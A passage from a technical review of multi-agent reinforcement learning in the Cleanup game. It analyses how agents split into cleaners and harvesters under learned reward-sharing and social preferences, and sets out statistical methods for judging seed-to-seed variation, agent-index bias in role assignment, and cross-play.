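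### Learned gifts and role inputs

In the team experiments, the trainer imposed reward sharing. LIO, a method from 2020, instead lets each agent learn how much reward to give the others. The giver estimates how this reward will change the recipient's next policy update, and how that change will then affect the giver's own reward.

*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) describes LIO's results on a small Cleanup map with two agents, one starting in the river and the other near the apples. Without gifts, the pair earns very little. With LIO, the agent nearer the river becomes the cleaner and the other becomes the harvester. The starting positions therefore determine the roles, which makes this an easier problem than dividing roles between agents with interchangeable starting positions.

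Kölle and colleagues also tested whether two agents would choose to share rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When both had to agree before their rewards were pooled, they learned to defect, for a total reward of −4 per round. Automatic pooling led them to cooperate, which raised the total to −2. Agents that could trade half-shares in each other's rewards also reached −2, but only after long training.

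*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds on LIO with a method called RESVO. Each agent learns what fraction of its reward to pass to every agent, including itself. The fractions an agent receives become an extra input to its policy, as a description of its role. The training objective also makes this description predictable from the agent's past behaviour, which discourages the role from changing quickly.

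RESVO also pushes the table of sharing fractions towards a chosen rank, k. With k = 2, every agent's row is a combination of two basic patterns. Li and colleagues set k to 2 for Cleanup because the game has two jobs, so the split is partly built into the training. In ten-agent groups, values of 3 and 4 also worked well. With k = 1 the agents learned similar roles, and with k = 9 their roles looked random.

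On a 10 × 10 map with two agents, both RESVO and LIO produced one cleaner and one harvester. The harvester kept giving reward to the cleaner. Under LIO, the cleaner also gave reward to the harvester, and its cleaning varied more. Under LToS and D3C, two other methods that learn how to share rewards, both agents cleaned almost nothing. Li and colleagues then trained ten agents on a larger map with ten seeds per method, where RESVO earned about twice as much reward as LIO. Adding RESVO's role input and rank constraint to LToS and D3C clearly improved both.

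Li and colleagues call RESVO's division of labour static and LIO's dynamic, partly because of how often each agent index became a cleaner across the ten seeds. That count measures whether the same indices become cleaners in different runs, not whether agents keep their roles within a run. Their printed rule also classifies an agent as a cleaner when it removes little waste, presumably by mistake.

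### One network or several

RESVO's role input is a learned version of a simpler input, the agent index. A trainer who uses one network for every agent can add this index to each observation, usually as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's own position. The network can then learn different behaviour for each index while sharing what it learns about finding waste and aiming the beam across all agents.

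The game of Chicken from earlier shows why this input matters. Suppose one network controls two agents, and the log-odds that they cooperate are b + c for agent 1 and b − c for agent 2. The shared part b applies to both agents, and c is the effect of the index. Each agent's experience pushes the network towards whatever raises that agent's own reward. If training averages the two gradients, then near the point where both cooperate half the time,

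db/dt = −b/4

dc/dt = +c/4.

The shared part returns to zero and the difference between the agents grows, at the same rates as for two separate policy-gradient learners. Without the index input, c is always zero, so only the stable direction remains and the agents cannot develop separate habits.

Agents that share one network may still divide the work within an episode because they see different things, and a network with memory can keep an agent on the job it started. These roles disappear when the next episode begins, unless the agents always start in the same places. The network can then use an agent's starting place as an index to identify which agent it is controlling.

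Separate networks are the simplest choice for studying how a split forms, because nothing forces the agents to stay alike. A paper that uses a shared network should report whether that network takes the agent's index as input.

### Nine learners under the same conditions

The studies above differ in their algorithms, maps, group sizes and training times, so their returns are hard to compare. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues trained many learners on one version of Cleanup, with a 25 × 18 map and episodes of 1,000 steps. Every agent was a separate PPO learner with its own network and could see the whole map. Training lasted 5 million steps, compared with 160 million in the credo experiments.

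They compared benevolence (valuing the others' average outcome), inequity aversion, and a form of social value orientation with the cosine and sine weights described earlier. In all three, an agent's outcome is the sum of its recent rewards, with older rewards counting less.

Each preference came in three versions:

- **True rewards.** The agent sees what the others earn, and the preference changes its reward. With inequity aversion, this is the 2018 method of Hughes and colleagues, but trained with PPO.
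- **Estimates in the reward.** The agent estimates what the others earn, as in Escape Room. A "look-ahead" can add what it expects them to earn next, so that an agent that has just cleaned doesn't appear to be far behind.
- **Estimates in the update.** The agent's own reward stays selfish. The estimates instead change how strongly each policy update reinforces an action, depending on whether things went better or worse than expected for the others.

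Mohamed and colleagues tuned each learner on three seeds, then trained the chosen setting from scratch on eight new ones. The table gives results for five agents, with 95% intervals across those eight seeds. The estimates exclude the look-ahead except where noted in the table.

| Preference | How others' outcomes enter | Collective return | Lowest agent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (selfish) | not used | 248 ± 198 | 5 ± 5 |
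| benevolence | true rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 |
| benevolence | estimates in the reward | 1,512 ± 140 | 0 |
| benevolence | estimates in the update | 1,286 ± 141 | 83 ± 17 |
| social value orientation | true rewards | 1,405 ± 316 | 5 ± 13 |
| social value orientation | estimates in the reward | 1,357 ± 192 | 0 |
| social value orientation | estimates in the update | 1,205 ± 39 | 84 ± 13 |
| inequity aversion | true rewards | 964 ± 107 | 96 ± 18 |
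| inequity aversion | estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 ± 23 |
| inequity aversion | estimates in the update | 590 ± 188 | 40 ± 33 |

The selfish agents did not fail completely. Their wide interval suggests that some groups kept apples growing part of the time, which fits the earlier argument that a selfish agent may clean if it also gets to eat.

#### Who cleaned

Mohamed and colleagues measured how much each agent cleaned under nine learners. The three versions that put estimates in the reward all used the look-ahead. In eight of the nine learners, the two poorest agents did between 71% and 100% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split, and the richest did almost none.

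Benevolence with true rewards produced one of the sharpest splits. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and the poorest ate none. When the update used estimates, the two poorest still did 89% of the cleaning, but the poorest ate 83 apples. Putting the estimates in the reward left the return as unequal as with true rewards, so the more equal result comes from where the estimates are used, not from the estimates themselves.

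The exception was inequity aversion with estimates in both the reward and the look-ahead. The group collected 1,353 apples, and its poorest agent got 252, close to the average of 271. Mohamed and colleagues write that every agent did about a fifth of the cleaning, but they also report that the two poorest did 51 ± 12% of it. Equal shares would have given those two 40%, so the agents shared the work but perhaps not equally.

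The other two inequity-averse learners split into cleaners and harvesters, so inequity aversion alone doesn't lead to sharing. With true rewards, an agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner may soon have apples to eat. A strong penalty for being better off stopped these agents from eating, so Mohamed and colleagues settled on a weak one. The look-ahead reduces this apparent gap, and adding it to the estimates doubled the group's return. Mohamed and colleagues say they have not tested this explanation directly.

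The split appeared early in training. The four learners that left their poorest agent with almost nothing were benevolence and social value orientation, each in two versions, one with true rewards and one with estimates in the reward. In all four, the poorest agent's return levelled off within the first 2 million of the 5 million steps and did not rise again. Longer training might still change the roles, since the runs were short compared with those in earlier Cleanup studies.

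#### When some agents value apples more

Mohamed and colleagues tested whether a built-in difference between agents determines who cleans. They made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 point to the rest. The group would earn most if the agents that earned 1 point per apple did the cleaning.

None of the learners reliably divided the work in this way. The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and so earned about twice as much. With true rewards, the others tended to clean slightly more, but the difference varied too much between seeds to count as an effect. Mohamed and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for agents with identical values, so retuning might have produced a clearer division.

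### Groups of three and seven

The split also appeared in smaller and larger groups. In this table, the returns of individual agents run from the highest earner to the lowest within each seed, averaged over the eight seeds:

| Agents | Learner | Collective return | Individual returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | selfish | 373 ± 206 | 172, 153, 48 |
| 3 | benevolence, true rewards | 1,010 ± 19 | 585, 425, 0 |
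| 3 | benevolence, estimates in the update | 768 ± 69 | 335, 260, 173 |
| 3 | social value orientation, estimates in the update | 807 ± 36 | 369, 242, 196 |
| 3 | inequity aversion, true rewards | 820 ± 37 | 361, 243, 216 |
| 3 | inequity aversion, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 664 ± 213 | 296, 207, 160 |
| 3 | inequity aversion, estimates in the update | 689 ± 32 | 257, 223, 209 |
| 7 | selfish | 313 ± 193 | 70, 60, 51, 49, 47, 31, 5 |
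| 7 | benevolence, true rewards | 2,609 ± 298 | 568, 555, 545, 541, 401, 0, 0 |
| 7 | benevolence, estimates in the update | 1,953 ± 174 | 426, 409, 383, 352, 285, 64, 34 |
| 7 | social value orientation, true rewards | 1,369 ± 623 | 276, 265, 251, 245, 239, 92, 0 |
| 7 | social value orientation, estimates in the update | 1,356 ± 111 | 266, 252, 244, 239, 231, 85, 39 |
| 7 | inequity aversion, true rewards | 345 ± 296 | 76, 65, 62, 55, 52, 23, 11 |
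| 7 | inequity aversion, estimates in the reward | 1,069 ± 116 | 178, 166, 162, 155, 150, 142, 116 |
| 7 | inequity aversion, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,006 ± 133 | 181, 166, 154, 143, 133, 129, 100 |

Under benevolence with true rewards, one of three agents and two of seven ate nothing. This is consistent with pure cleaning, but returns alone can't rule out that these agents were idle.

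Mohamed and colleagues report cleaning shares for two of the seven-agent learners. If the work and the apples were divided equally, the two poorest agents would have 29% of each. Under benevolence with estimates in the update, they did 86 ± 9% of the cleaning and got 5% of the apples. Under inequity aversion with estimates in the reward, the two poorest did 34 ± 7% of the cleaning and got 24% of the apples. This second group had no look-ahead, so seven agents can share the work without it.

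With three agents, the benevolent agents put a weight of only 0.01 on the others' average outcome, but each apple counts for many steps, as with the guilt penalty. If the running total is multiplied by f at each step, an apple eaten by one of the two other agents is eventually worth 0.01 / (2 × (1 − f)) as much as one of the agent's own, again ignoring discounting. With f = 0.97, for example, that is about a sixth. A cleaner would then do better to stay at the river if leaving made the others lose more than six apples for each one it gained.

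### When agents see only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues also retuned their learners for the 15 × 15 window of the 2018 game and trained them for 7 million steps, with and without memory in the network.

| Learner | Apples, no memory | Apples, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| benevolence, true rewards | about 1,900 | 2,196 |
| benevolence, estimates in the update | about 1,280 | 1,725 |
| inequity aversion, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 0 | about 400 |

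Agents still split into cleaners and harvesters when they had a smaller view. Under benevolence with true rewards, the poorest agent again ate no apples, with or without memory. Using estimated rewards in the update instead divided the apples more evenly, and the version with memory had the highest Nash welfare of any learner, at 224.

The learner that had shared the work collapsed. Its reward estimates still had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards, so the look-ahead probably caused the collapse. The look-ahead estimates the value of another agent's position from a window that shows a different part of the map, which can make an inequity-averse agent react to inequality that doesn't exist.

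Two further tests of agents without memory support this. Removing the look-ahead from the failed learner raised its return from 0 to 111 apples. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards collected 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it. The method that worked when agents could see the whole map is therefore not a reliable way to get them to share the cleaning in the standard partial-view game.

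### Is splitting more efficient than sharing?

A common argument for fixed roles is that specialists waste less time walking between the river and the orchard. The table compares the benevolent learner with true rewards, which splits, with the learner whose agents had the most equal returns at each group size:

| Agents | Split | Most equal returns | Extra apples from the split |
|---|---|---|---|
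| 3 | 1,010 ± 19 | 689 ± 32 | 47% |
| 5 | 1,530 ± 289 | 1,353 ± 93 | 13% |
| 7 | 2,609 ± 298 | 1,069 ± 116 | 144% |

The two learners' intervals are far apart for three and seven agents, and the splitting learner also beat every other learner in the table of individual returns at those sizes. For five agents, the sharing learner's interval lies inside the splitting learner's. The difference is 177 apples, with a 95% interval from about −117 to 471 if the two sets of eight runs are treated as independent, so the five-agent runs don't establish which learner is more productive.

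The evidence is slightly stronger for a learner that splits roles more consistently. Benevolence with estimates in the reward and no look-ahead collected 1,512 ± 140 apples, 159 more than the sharing learner, with an interval for the difference of about 4 to 314. That interval barely excludes zero, and choosing one favourable comparison after seeing all the results weakens the evidence further.

#### Whether the choice of settings favoured splits

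Mohamed and colleagues chose their main settings by collective return, which does not depend on how the apples are divided among agents. They scored each candidate by its average return across the tuning seeds minus the standard deviation. Among the most productive five-agent settings (above about 1,000 apples), some produced even more but left certain agents with little. Choosing by collective return could therefore favour a split.

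They also chose settings by Nash welfare, which falls sharply when one agent gets nothing. Of all the five-agent learners, social value orientation with true rewards had the highest collective return in tuning, and the sharing learner had the highest Nash welfare. On the new seeds, these two collected 1,405 and 1,353 apples, a 4% gap. The 13% gap comes from a benevolent learner that did better on the new seeds than expected from its tuning results.

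Within a given learner, however, the choice of measure mattered much less. Both measures led to the same setting for 16 of 21 five-agent learners. When Mohamed and colleagues chose settings by Nash welfare, the group using benevolence with true rewards collected 1,159 apples, and its poorest agent got 3. The group using social value orientation with true rewards collected 1,710, and its poorest agent got none. Choosing by collective return therefore affected which learner ranked first, but it did not create the splits.

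#### What the gap measures

The groups being compared differ in their preferences as well as their division of work. An inequity-averse agent can lose reward by eating an apple, so a group of such agents may eat less for reasons unrelated to walking.

The seven-agent results suggest that this matters. Sharing groups with the look-ahead collected 1,353 apples with five agents but only 1,006 with seven. If waste arrives at the same rate in both games, seven agents could at least match five by leaving two idle. The drop therefore suggests that the agents failed to learn, rather than that sharing necessarily lowers the harvest in larger groups.

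The harvesters' returns support the same conclusion. In the benevolent groups, the most successful harvesters ate between about 510 and 585 apples at every group size. At 550 apples each, two full-time harvesters could have collected as many apples as the seven inequity-averse agents ate together. The equivalent of five agents' effort went into cleaning, walking or waiting for apples, although two cleaners were enough in the group that split.

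Walking should cause a much smaller loss than that. Suppose crossing the 25 × 18 map takes 25 steps, and each of five agents makes two return trips to the river per episode, cleaning for 200 steps each time. On average, two agents would be cleaning at any moment, and each agent would spend 100 of its 1,000 steps walking. A loss of about 10% is close to the gap in the five-agent groups, but that gap is too uncertain to confirm the estimate.

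The role-rotating program in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* did even better, with almost no loss in total reward. A fair test for learned policies would give both groups the same reward and the same number of agents at the river, and vary only whether the agents swap places.

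## How the split varies from seed to seed

Most of the returns in the last few tables are averages over eight training runs, each with a different random seed. An average of 1,530 apples can come from eight similar groups, or from several excellent groups and a few that failed. Even if all eight groups split into cleaners and harvesters, they may differ in how strictly the agents keep to their roles and in which agents do the cleaning.

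These invented results for a five-agent game show the differences separately:

| Seed | Tiles removed | Effective number of cleaners | Agents that clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 2.0 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 540 | 2.2 | 1 and 4 |
| 3 | 515 | 1.9 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 525 | 2.1 | 1 and 5 |
| 5 | 535 | 2.0 | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | 520 | 2.3 | 1 and 2 |
| 7 | 510 | 1.8 | 1 and 3 |
| 8 | 530 | 2.1 | 4 and 5 |

The agents split into cleaners and harvesters on every seed, and the depth of the split barely varied. Which two agents became cleaners did vary, although agent 1 was one of them on seven of the eight seeds.

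Papers on Cleanup rarely include a table like this. Most report averages over all the agents in a group, or rank the agents within each seed before averaging. Both methods lose the information in the last column.

### Each training run counts once

More test episodes measure one trained group's behaviour more precisely, but they don't show what another training run would have produced. A thousand test episodes from each of three seeds are only three observations of training. The five agents in a run aren't five independent observations either, because each agent's role depends on what the others do.

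Zhang and Zhao treat the training seed as the unit of replication in their October 2026 public-goods study of 448 producers and 192 free-riders on a ring of 64 patches. They fixed each agent's type in advance, so the study can't show how agents come to produce or free-ride, but its reporting is a good model for work on Cleanup.

Each main condition had ten populations, each trained from a different seed, and yes-or-no outcomes were reported as counts. For example, populations formed bands that travelled around the ring on all ten seeds in two conditions and on none in the others.

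Where two conditions used the same seeds, Zhang and Zhao compared them seed by seed. In the partner test described earlier, the producers clustered less with trained free-riders than with randomly moving ones on all ten seeds. If the change of partner had no effect, all ten differences would be in the same direction with probability 0.002. Total welfare fell by an average of 45, but the effect is uncertain because the 95% interval was −96 to 4.

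Two details matter for a replication. Their intervals come from bootstrapping, which means resampling the ten seed results many times and taking the middle 95% of the resulting averages. With only ten seeds, this method gives intervals that are too narrow, typically by about 18% compared with a standard t interval. Some of their counts are also of test runs. A result of 49 out of 50 comes from five tests of each of ten trained populations, so it is weaker evidence than 49 successes in 50 separate trainings.

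### Whether a split forms

A learner that has never failed may still fail fairly often. If each run fails with probability f, then n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every seed tested produces a split, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95% after one seed, 63% after three and 31% after eight, and it takes 59 seeds to bring it below 5%. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* describes a clean split in one set of seven agents, which shows that such a split is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would form.

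Small differences in counts are also weak evidence. In the Escape Room experiments with a standing ledger, Mohamed and colleagues found shared roles on eight of eight seeds for some learners and six of eight for others. If two learners were equally reliable and had two failures between them, both failures would fall on a given learner 23% of the time. The change from shared roles on no seeds without the ledger to all eight with it is much harder to attribute to chance, since random relabelling of the 16 runs would produce it once in 12,870 tries.

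#### Recovering failures from a mean

A published mean and interval are sometimes enough to work out each seed's result. In the five-agent Escape Room, agents with a social value orientation and access to true rewards averaged 14.9 ± 5.0 points without the ledger, out of a maximum of 17. Seven seeds at 17 and one at 0 would produce exactly these figures. The lowest agent return, −0.88 ± 0.30, also fits seven seeds at −1 and one at 0. The split therefore almost certainly formed on seven seeds and failed on one. With one failure in eight, the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from 0.3% to 53%.

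The selfish agents in Cleanup are harder to interpret. For eight seeds, the half-width of a 95% t interval is about 0.84 times the standard deviation between seeds, so the published intervals imply these spreads:

| Agents | Collective return of selfish agents | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 246 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 237 |
| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 231 |

With five agents, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean, so some selfish groups did much better than others. Four groups that collected 500 apples and four that collected none would give similar figures, and so would eight groups spread gradually from 0 to about 700. The returns also don't show whether the better groups divided the labour or had all five agents clean part of the time.

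#### The failure rate depends on the settings

A count of successful seeds applies only to the learner and settings used. When Zhang and Zhao raised the producers' learning rate from 0.079 to 0.126 and left the free-riders' rate at 0.05, the number of seeds with travelling bands rose from 0 to 19 out of 20. If roles in Cleanup are as sensitive to the learning rate, two laboratories using the same method at different learning rates could find that roles split in every seed or in none.

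Tuning also affects the spread. Mohamed and colleagues used a tuning score that subtracts the standard deviation between seeds, which favours settings that perform consistently. Their published spreads are therefore probably smaller than an untuned learner's. Tuning on too few seeds can have the opposite effect. For the experiments with a partial view of the map, they tuned on only two seeds, and the setting they chose for selfish agents with memory then collected just three apples per episode on new seeds.

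### How deep the split is

The same average depth can come from a split that sometimes fails to form or from one that always forms but varies in strength. With five agents, a social value orientation and true rewards, the two poorest agents did 86 ± 16% of the cleaning. The interval reaches 102%, but a share can't exceed 100%, so the eight results must be lopsided, with many near 100% and at least one well below.

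Two invented sets of results both give 86 ± 16%:

- The two poorest agents do 93% of the cleaning on seven seeds and 40% on the eighth.
- They do 100% on four seeds, and 90%, 80%, 65% and 50% on the others.

In the first set, the agents share the work equally on one seed and split sharply into cleaners and harvesters on the others. In the second, the split ranges from sharp to weak across seeds. A plot with one dot per seed would show the difference.

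The number of cleaners can also vary from seed to seed while the split stays sharp. Mohamed and colleagues note that one or two agents did nothing but clean under benevolence with estimates in the reward. Averaging apples by rank across seeds can make such variation look like part-time harvesting. Their seven benevolent agents with true rewards averaged 568, 555, 545, 541, 401, 0 and 0 apples, from richest to poorest. The agent with 401 might harvest a little less than the others on every seed. But the average would be the same if the fifth-ranked agent ate 535 apples on six seeds and none on the other two, where three agents would then have eaten nothing.

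Some learners are much more consistent across seeds than others. When two of five agents valued apples at 2 points each, the learners with true rewards varied widely from seed to seed, and on some seeds a single agent ate more than 700 apples. Inequity-averse agents that had estimates in the reward and a look-ahead divided the apples and the cleaning almost equally on every seed.

### What ranking adds and hides

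As noted earlier, ranking makes equal agents look unequal. If their average returns vary by chance with a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and the worst depends on the size of the group:

| Agents | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap, in standard deviations | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 2.70 | 3.08 |

Running more seeds narrows the confidence intervals around the ranked averages but doesn't remove this gap, so the curves for "richest" and "poorest" can end up clearly separated even though no agent has a lasting advantage.

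The expected gap can be used to check published results. In the five-agent group that shared the cleaning, agents collected 271 apples on average and the poorest collected 252. The lowest of five equal agents falls 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average, so a standard deviation of 16 apples would explain the 19-apple gap. Each agent's figure is an average over 20 episodes, so the standard deviation of its harvest across single episodes would have to be about 73 apples, if episodes are independent. Chance variation of a similar size could not explain the results of the seven-agent group above, where four agents averaged over 540 apples and two ate none.

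An experimenter with episode-level data can measure how large a gap ranking alone produces when no agent has a lasting role. They shuffle the agents' returns within each episode, average each agent's returns over episodes, rank the agents again and record the gap between the top and the bottom, then repeat this many times. An observed gap well above the resulting range is evidence of lasting roles.

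Ranking also hides which agent takes which role. Mohamed and colleagues say that their ranked curves "do not follow one agent across seeds", so the curves can't show whether an agent's index is related to poor performance.

### Testing role assignment

If the rules, starting conditions and learning algorithm treat every agent index alike, swapping two labels makes no difference, so every assignment of roles to indices is equally likely across random seeds. This holds however the agents learn, even if early chance events fix the roles permanently within a run. If one index takes a particular role more often than the others across many seeds, something in the set-up therefore treats the agents differently.

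The procedure is simple:

1. Before training, choose a definition of a cleaner, such as an agent that does at least 30% of the cleaning.
2. Train one group per seed, then classify its agents from test episodes in which they no longer learn.
3. Record the roles by agent index. Keep failed runs in the count of failures, but leave them out of the table of roles.
4. Count how often each index cleans and compare the counts with equal chances.
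5. If the counts are too uneven, look for a cause in the game or the code.

With two cleaners among five agents, each index belongs to four of the ten possible pairs. Each index should therefore clean in 40% of runs, or 3.2 times in eight. The invented table at the start of this section gives these counts:

| Agent index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs as a cleaner | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

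The probability that one index, chosen before seeing the results, cleans in at least seven of eight runs is

8 × 0.4⁷ × 0.6 + 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0085.

If the experimenter singles out agent 1 only after looking at the table, the calculation has to allow for all five indices. The probability that any index reaches seven is at most about 0.043, five times the probability for agent 1 alone. This is low enough to justify checking the code, but it does not prove a bias.

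Other patterns are less surprising than they look. The agent at an index chosen in advance has a 1.7% chance of never cleaning in eight runs, but the chance that this happens for at least one index may be as high as 8.4%. The chance that some pair of cleaners appears more than once is 98%, because there are only ten possible pairs.

A test of overall unevenness can give a different answer from a test of the largest count. For two cleaners among five agents, let c_i be the number of runs in which agent i cleans and n the number of runs. The statistic is

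Q = sum of (c_i − 0.4n)² / (0.3n).

If the chances are equal, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The invented counts give Q = 18.8 / 2.4 = 7.8, and the probability of a value at least this large is about 0.10. This test is less sensitive than the other to a single favoured index because it covers every kind of unevenness. The experimenter should choose between the two tests before looking at the counts.

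If the number of cleaners changes from run to run, neither formula applies directly. The experimenter can instead shuffle the labels within each run many times and see how often the largest count matches or exceeds the observed one. The same method works on each index's average cleaning share, which requires no threshold between cleaners and harvesters.

#### How many seeds are enough

This table is for two cleaners among five agents, with the chance of falsely flagging any agent index kept below 5%. The last two columns show how often the test would detect an index that cleans in 80% or 60% of runs.

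| Seeds | Upper bound on failure rate after no failures | Runs one index must clean in | Detection if the true rate is 80% | Detection if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | not possible | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | not possible | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 31% | 7 | 50% | 11% |
| 10 | 26% | 9 | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 14 | 91% | 25% |
| 50 | 6% | 29 | over 99% | 67% |

With five seeds, even an agent index that cleans in every run narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold. A test with ten seeds detects a bias less often than one with eight, because the required number of runs must be a whole number, which makes the test stricter at ten.

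Eight or ten seeds are enough to show that a split usually forms, but not that every agent has an equal chance of becoming a cleaner. Twenty would be a reasonable minimum for a paper that makes claims about role assignment, and detecting a mild bias in which agents become cleaners takes 50 or more. Small versions of the game make it practical to run that many.

### Finding the cause of a bias

The starting position is the first thing to check. If agent 1 always starts by the river, it gets more early practice at cleaning than the others. Swapping the starting positions and training new groups tests whether this matters. If the preference for cleaning moves to whichever agent now starts by the river, the preference comes from the map.

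The order in which the program processes agents can also affect the split, as in the version of Cleanup that resolved cleaning beams by index. An experimenter can test for this by moving trained networks between index slots while keeping each network's starting place the same. If a network that cleaned as agent 1 still cleans as agent 4, the role comes from its policy. If whichever network is in slot 1 does most of the cleaning, the cause is probably in the game code.

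Random number handling is a less obvious reason why the same agents might become cleaners in every run. If the code sets agent 1's initial weights from the number 1, agent 2's from the number 2 and so on, regardless of the run's seed, every run starts with the same five networks, and any early advantage one of them has will recur. The experimenter can test whether the initial weights matter by fixing them and varying only the exploration. If eight such runs all produce the same pair of cleaners, the weights almost certainly matter, because if every pair were equally likely, the last seven runs would all match the first only once in ten million tries.

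Comparing two learning rules on the same seeds can also help show whether starting placements influence who cleans. In the study by Zhang and Zhao, runs with the same seed shared their starting placements under every condition, but not their random actions. If a Cleanup experiment used the same design and placement had no effect on roles, two learning rules would produce the same pair of cleaners on about one seed in ten. Four or more matches in ten seeds would then have a probability of only 0.013, and would suggest that placement has an effect.

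Agents can also switch roles during training. The travelling bands on the ring involve a similar choice, since left and right are equivalent and each population has to settle on one direction. When Zhang and Zhao trained five seeds of one condition for eight times as long, the preferred direction reversed once on each seed. Cleanup roles may be more stable, but an experimenter should record them at several points in training before concluding that a run has settled on particular cleaners.

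### Published evidence by agent index

There is little direct evidence on role assignment in Cleanup. Li and colleagues published a count by agent index that covers ten agents, ten seeds and four methods. They conclude that the same agents tended to keep the same roles across seeds under their own method, RESVO, and under LToS and D3C, while roles varied more under LIO. Their printed rule for identifying cleaners appears to contain an error, which makes the count harder to interpret.

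Chance also produces a lot of unevenness in a table of that size. If half of the ten agents, chosen at random, cleaned in each run, each index would clean five times on average, but the busiest would typically clean about seven times and the least busy about three. An index would have to clean in all ten runs to stand out, because there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten indices cleans in nine or more.

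If the same agent indices clean consistently across seeds, the likely cause is an asymmetry between the agents, such as different starting positions, rather than more stable roles within each run. This may have happened in the two-agent game that Li and colleagues tested. Agent 2 became the cleaner under both RESVO and LIO, perhaps because the agents start in unequal places on LIO's small map. This is weak evidence, though, because two methods would agree half the time by chance.

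Radke and colleagues map each agent's behaviour in one run per team size. Agents 0 and 3 cleaned in the team of four, and agents 0, 3 and 4 cleaned in the team of six. This overlap is weak evidence that particular agents tend to become cleaners, because three cleaners drawn at random from six agents would include both 0 and 3 one time in five. Radke and colleagues also report that teams of six consistently had three cleaners and three harvesters, which supports a stable number of cleaners but doesn't show whether the same agents cleaned each time.

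The best evidence that chance decides which agent takes which role comes from Escape Room. Over 20 seeds, the five benevolent agents with a standing ledger had exit rates between 35% and 41%, which are probably averages for each agent index. If the standard deviation within each run was 0.13, as on the first eight seeds, random assignment would put the highest and lowest averages about 8 percentage points apart, which is consistent with the observed gap of 6 points.

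Records for language-model agents could support the same kind of test. Guo and colleagues label the agents' own notes by seed, agent and trial. On seed 908, agent A reported eating 39 apples without entering the river, while agent C, a copy of the same model, reported clearing 49 cells and eating nothing. Guo and colleagues chose these notes to illustrate free-riding, so the notes can't show how often agent A harvests.

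A role table for hand-written or generated programs needs a different interpretation, because an agent's index can determine its role by design. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, the rotating program for ten agents calculates each agent's role from its index and the time step, so agents 1, 4 and 8 start as cleaners on every seed.

### Mixing agents from different seeds

Cross-play tests how agents from different training runs perform together. The results are usually compared with self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with. If each run develops its own conventions, mixed groups do worse.

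Suppose two of five agents become pure cleaners on each seed, and any index is equally likely to clean. The experimenter now builds a group of five by taking one agent at random from each of five seeds. If the agents keep their old roles, the number of cleaners will vary:

| Cleaners in the mixed group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 26% | 35% | 23% | 8% | 1% |

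Only about a third of the mixed groups have the two cleaners that every original group had, and another third have too few. Agents that choose their roles by watching the others could avoid this problem, and their mixed groups would do about as well as the original ones.

Cross-play can also reveal whether an agent's index affects its role. The experimenter forms one set of mixed groups by taking agent 1 from one seed, agent 2 from another and so on, so that each index appears once. They form a second set by choosing agents without regard to index. If the same two indices clean on every seed, every group in the first set has two cleaners, while the number varies in the second. If role assignment is random, the two sets should perform alike.

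The results should be analysed by seed because each seed appears in many combinations. Eight seeds form 28 pairs, and three unusual seeds would affect 18 of them. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) warns of this problem in work on zero-shot coordination, which trains agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. The study used 176 policies from 22 implementations, an average of eight each, and found that agents coordinated equally well within and across implementations. With fewer policies, three unusual seeds could have made one implementation look like a poor partner. Bootstrapping whole seeds rather than individual pairings gives a more realistic confidence interval.

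Evidence from other tasks doesn't settle what would happen in Cleanup. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested driving agents from five seeds and found that cross-play results closely matched self-play results, so agents from different seeds had not developed incompatible conventions. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) found that agents trained with cooperative learning algorithms generally did significantly better with agents trained by the same algorithm. On one task where the gap was relatively small, VDN agents scored 19.9 in self-play and averaged 18.1 with agents from other algorithms. Those mixed teams differed in algorithm as well as training run, so the loss may have little to do with seeds.

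The closest test in Cleanup comes from *Role Play* (2024), which paired an adaptive agent with separately trained partners in a two-player version. The agent cleaned all the time with a selfish or an inequity-averse partner. With a partner trained on the group's total reward, it cleaned while the partner harvested, then harvested when the partner left the orchard. Its role therefore depended on its partner, but the method was designed to make it adapt. Because the partners had learned from different rewards, the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary cleaners and harvesters from different seeds could work together.

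## Whether the split appears in other games, language models and people

Most of the evidence so far comes from one game with two unusual features. Cleaning and harvesting happen on opposite sides of the map, and only harvesting earns reward. A role split in a game without those features may have a different cause.

### Overcooked and the limits of working side by side

In Overcooked, both agents receive the reward for every soup, so neither gains by leaving the work to the other. In 2025, Mieczkowski and colleagues used the game to test whether the kitchen predicts how far two agents specialise. They expected the agents to act as generalists if both could make whole soups side by side, and to divide the steps if they would otherwise queue for the same pot.

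The prediction adapts Amdahl's law, a rule in computing for how much faster a job runs on extra processors when part of it can use only one. For two agents, the expected speed-up from working side by side is

S = 1 / (sum over subtasks of f_i / s_i).

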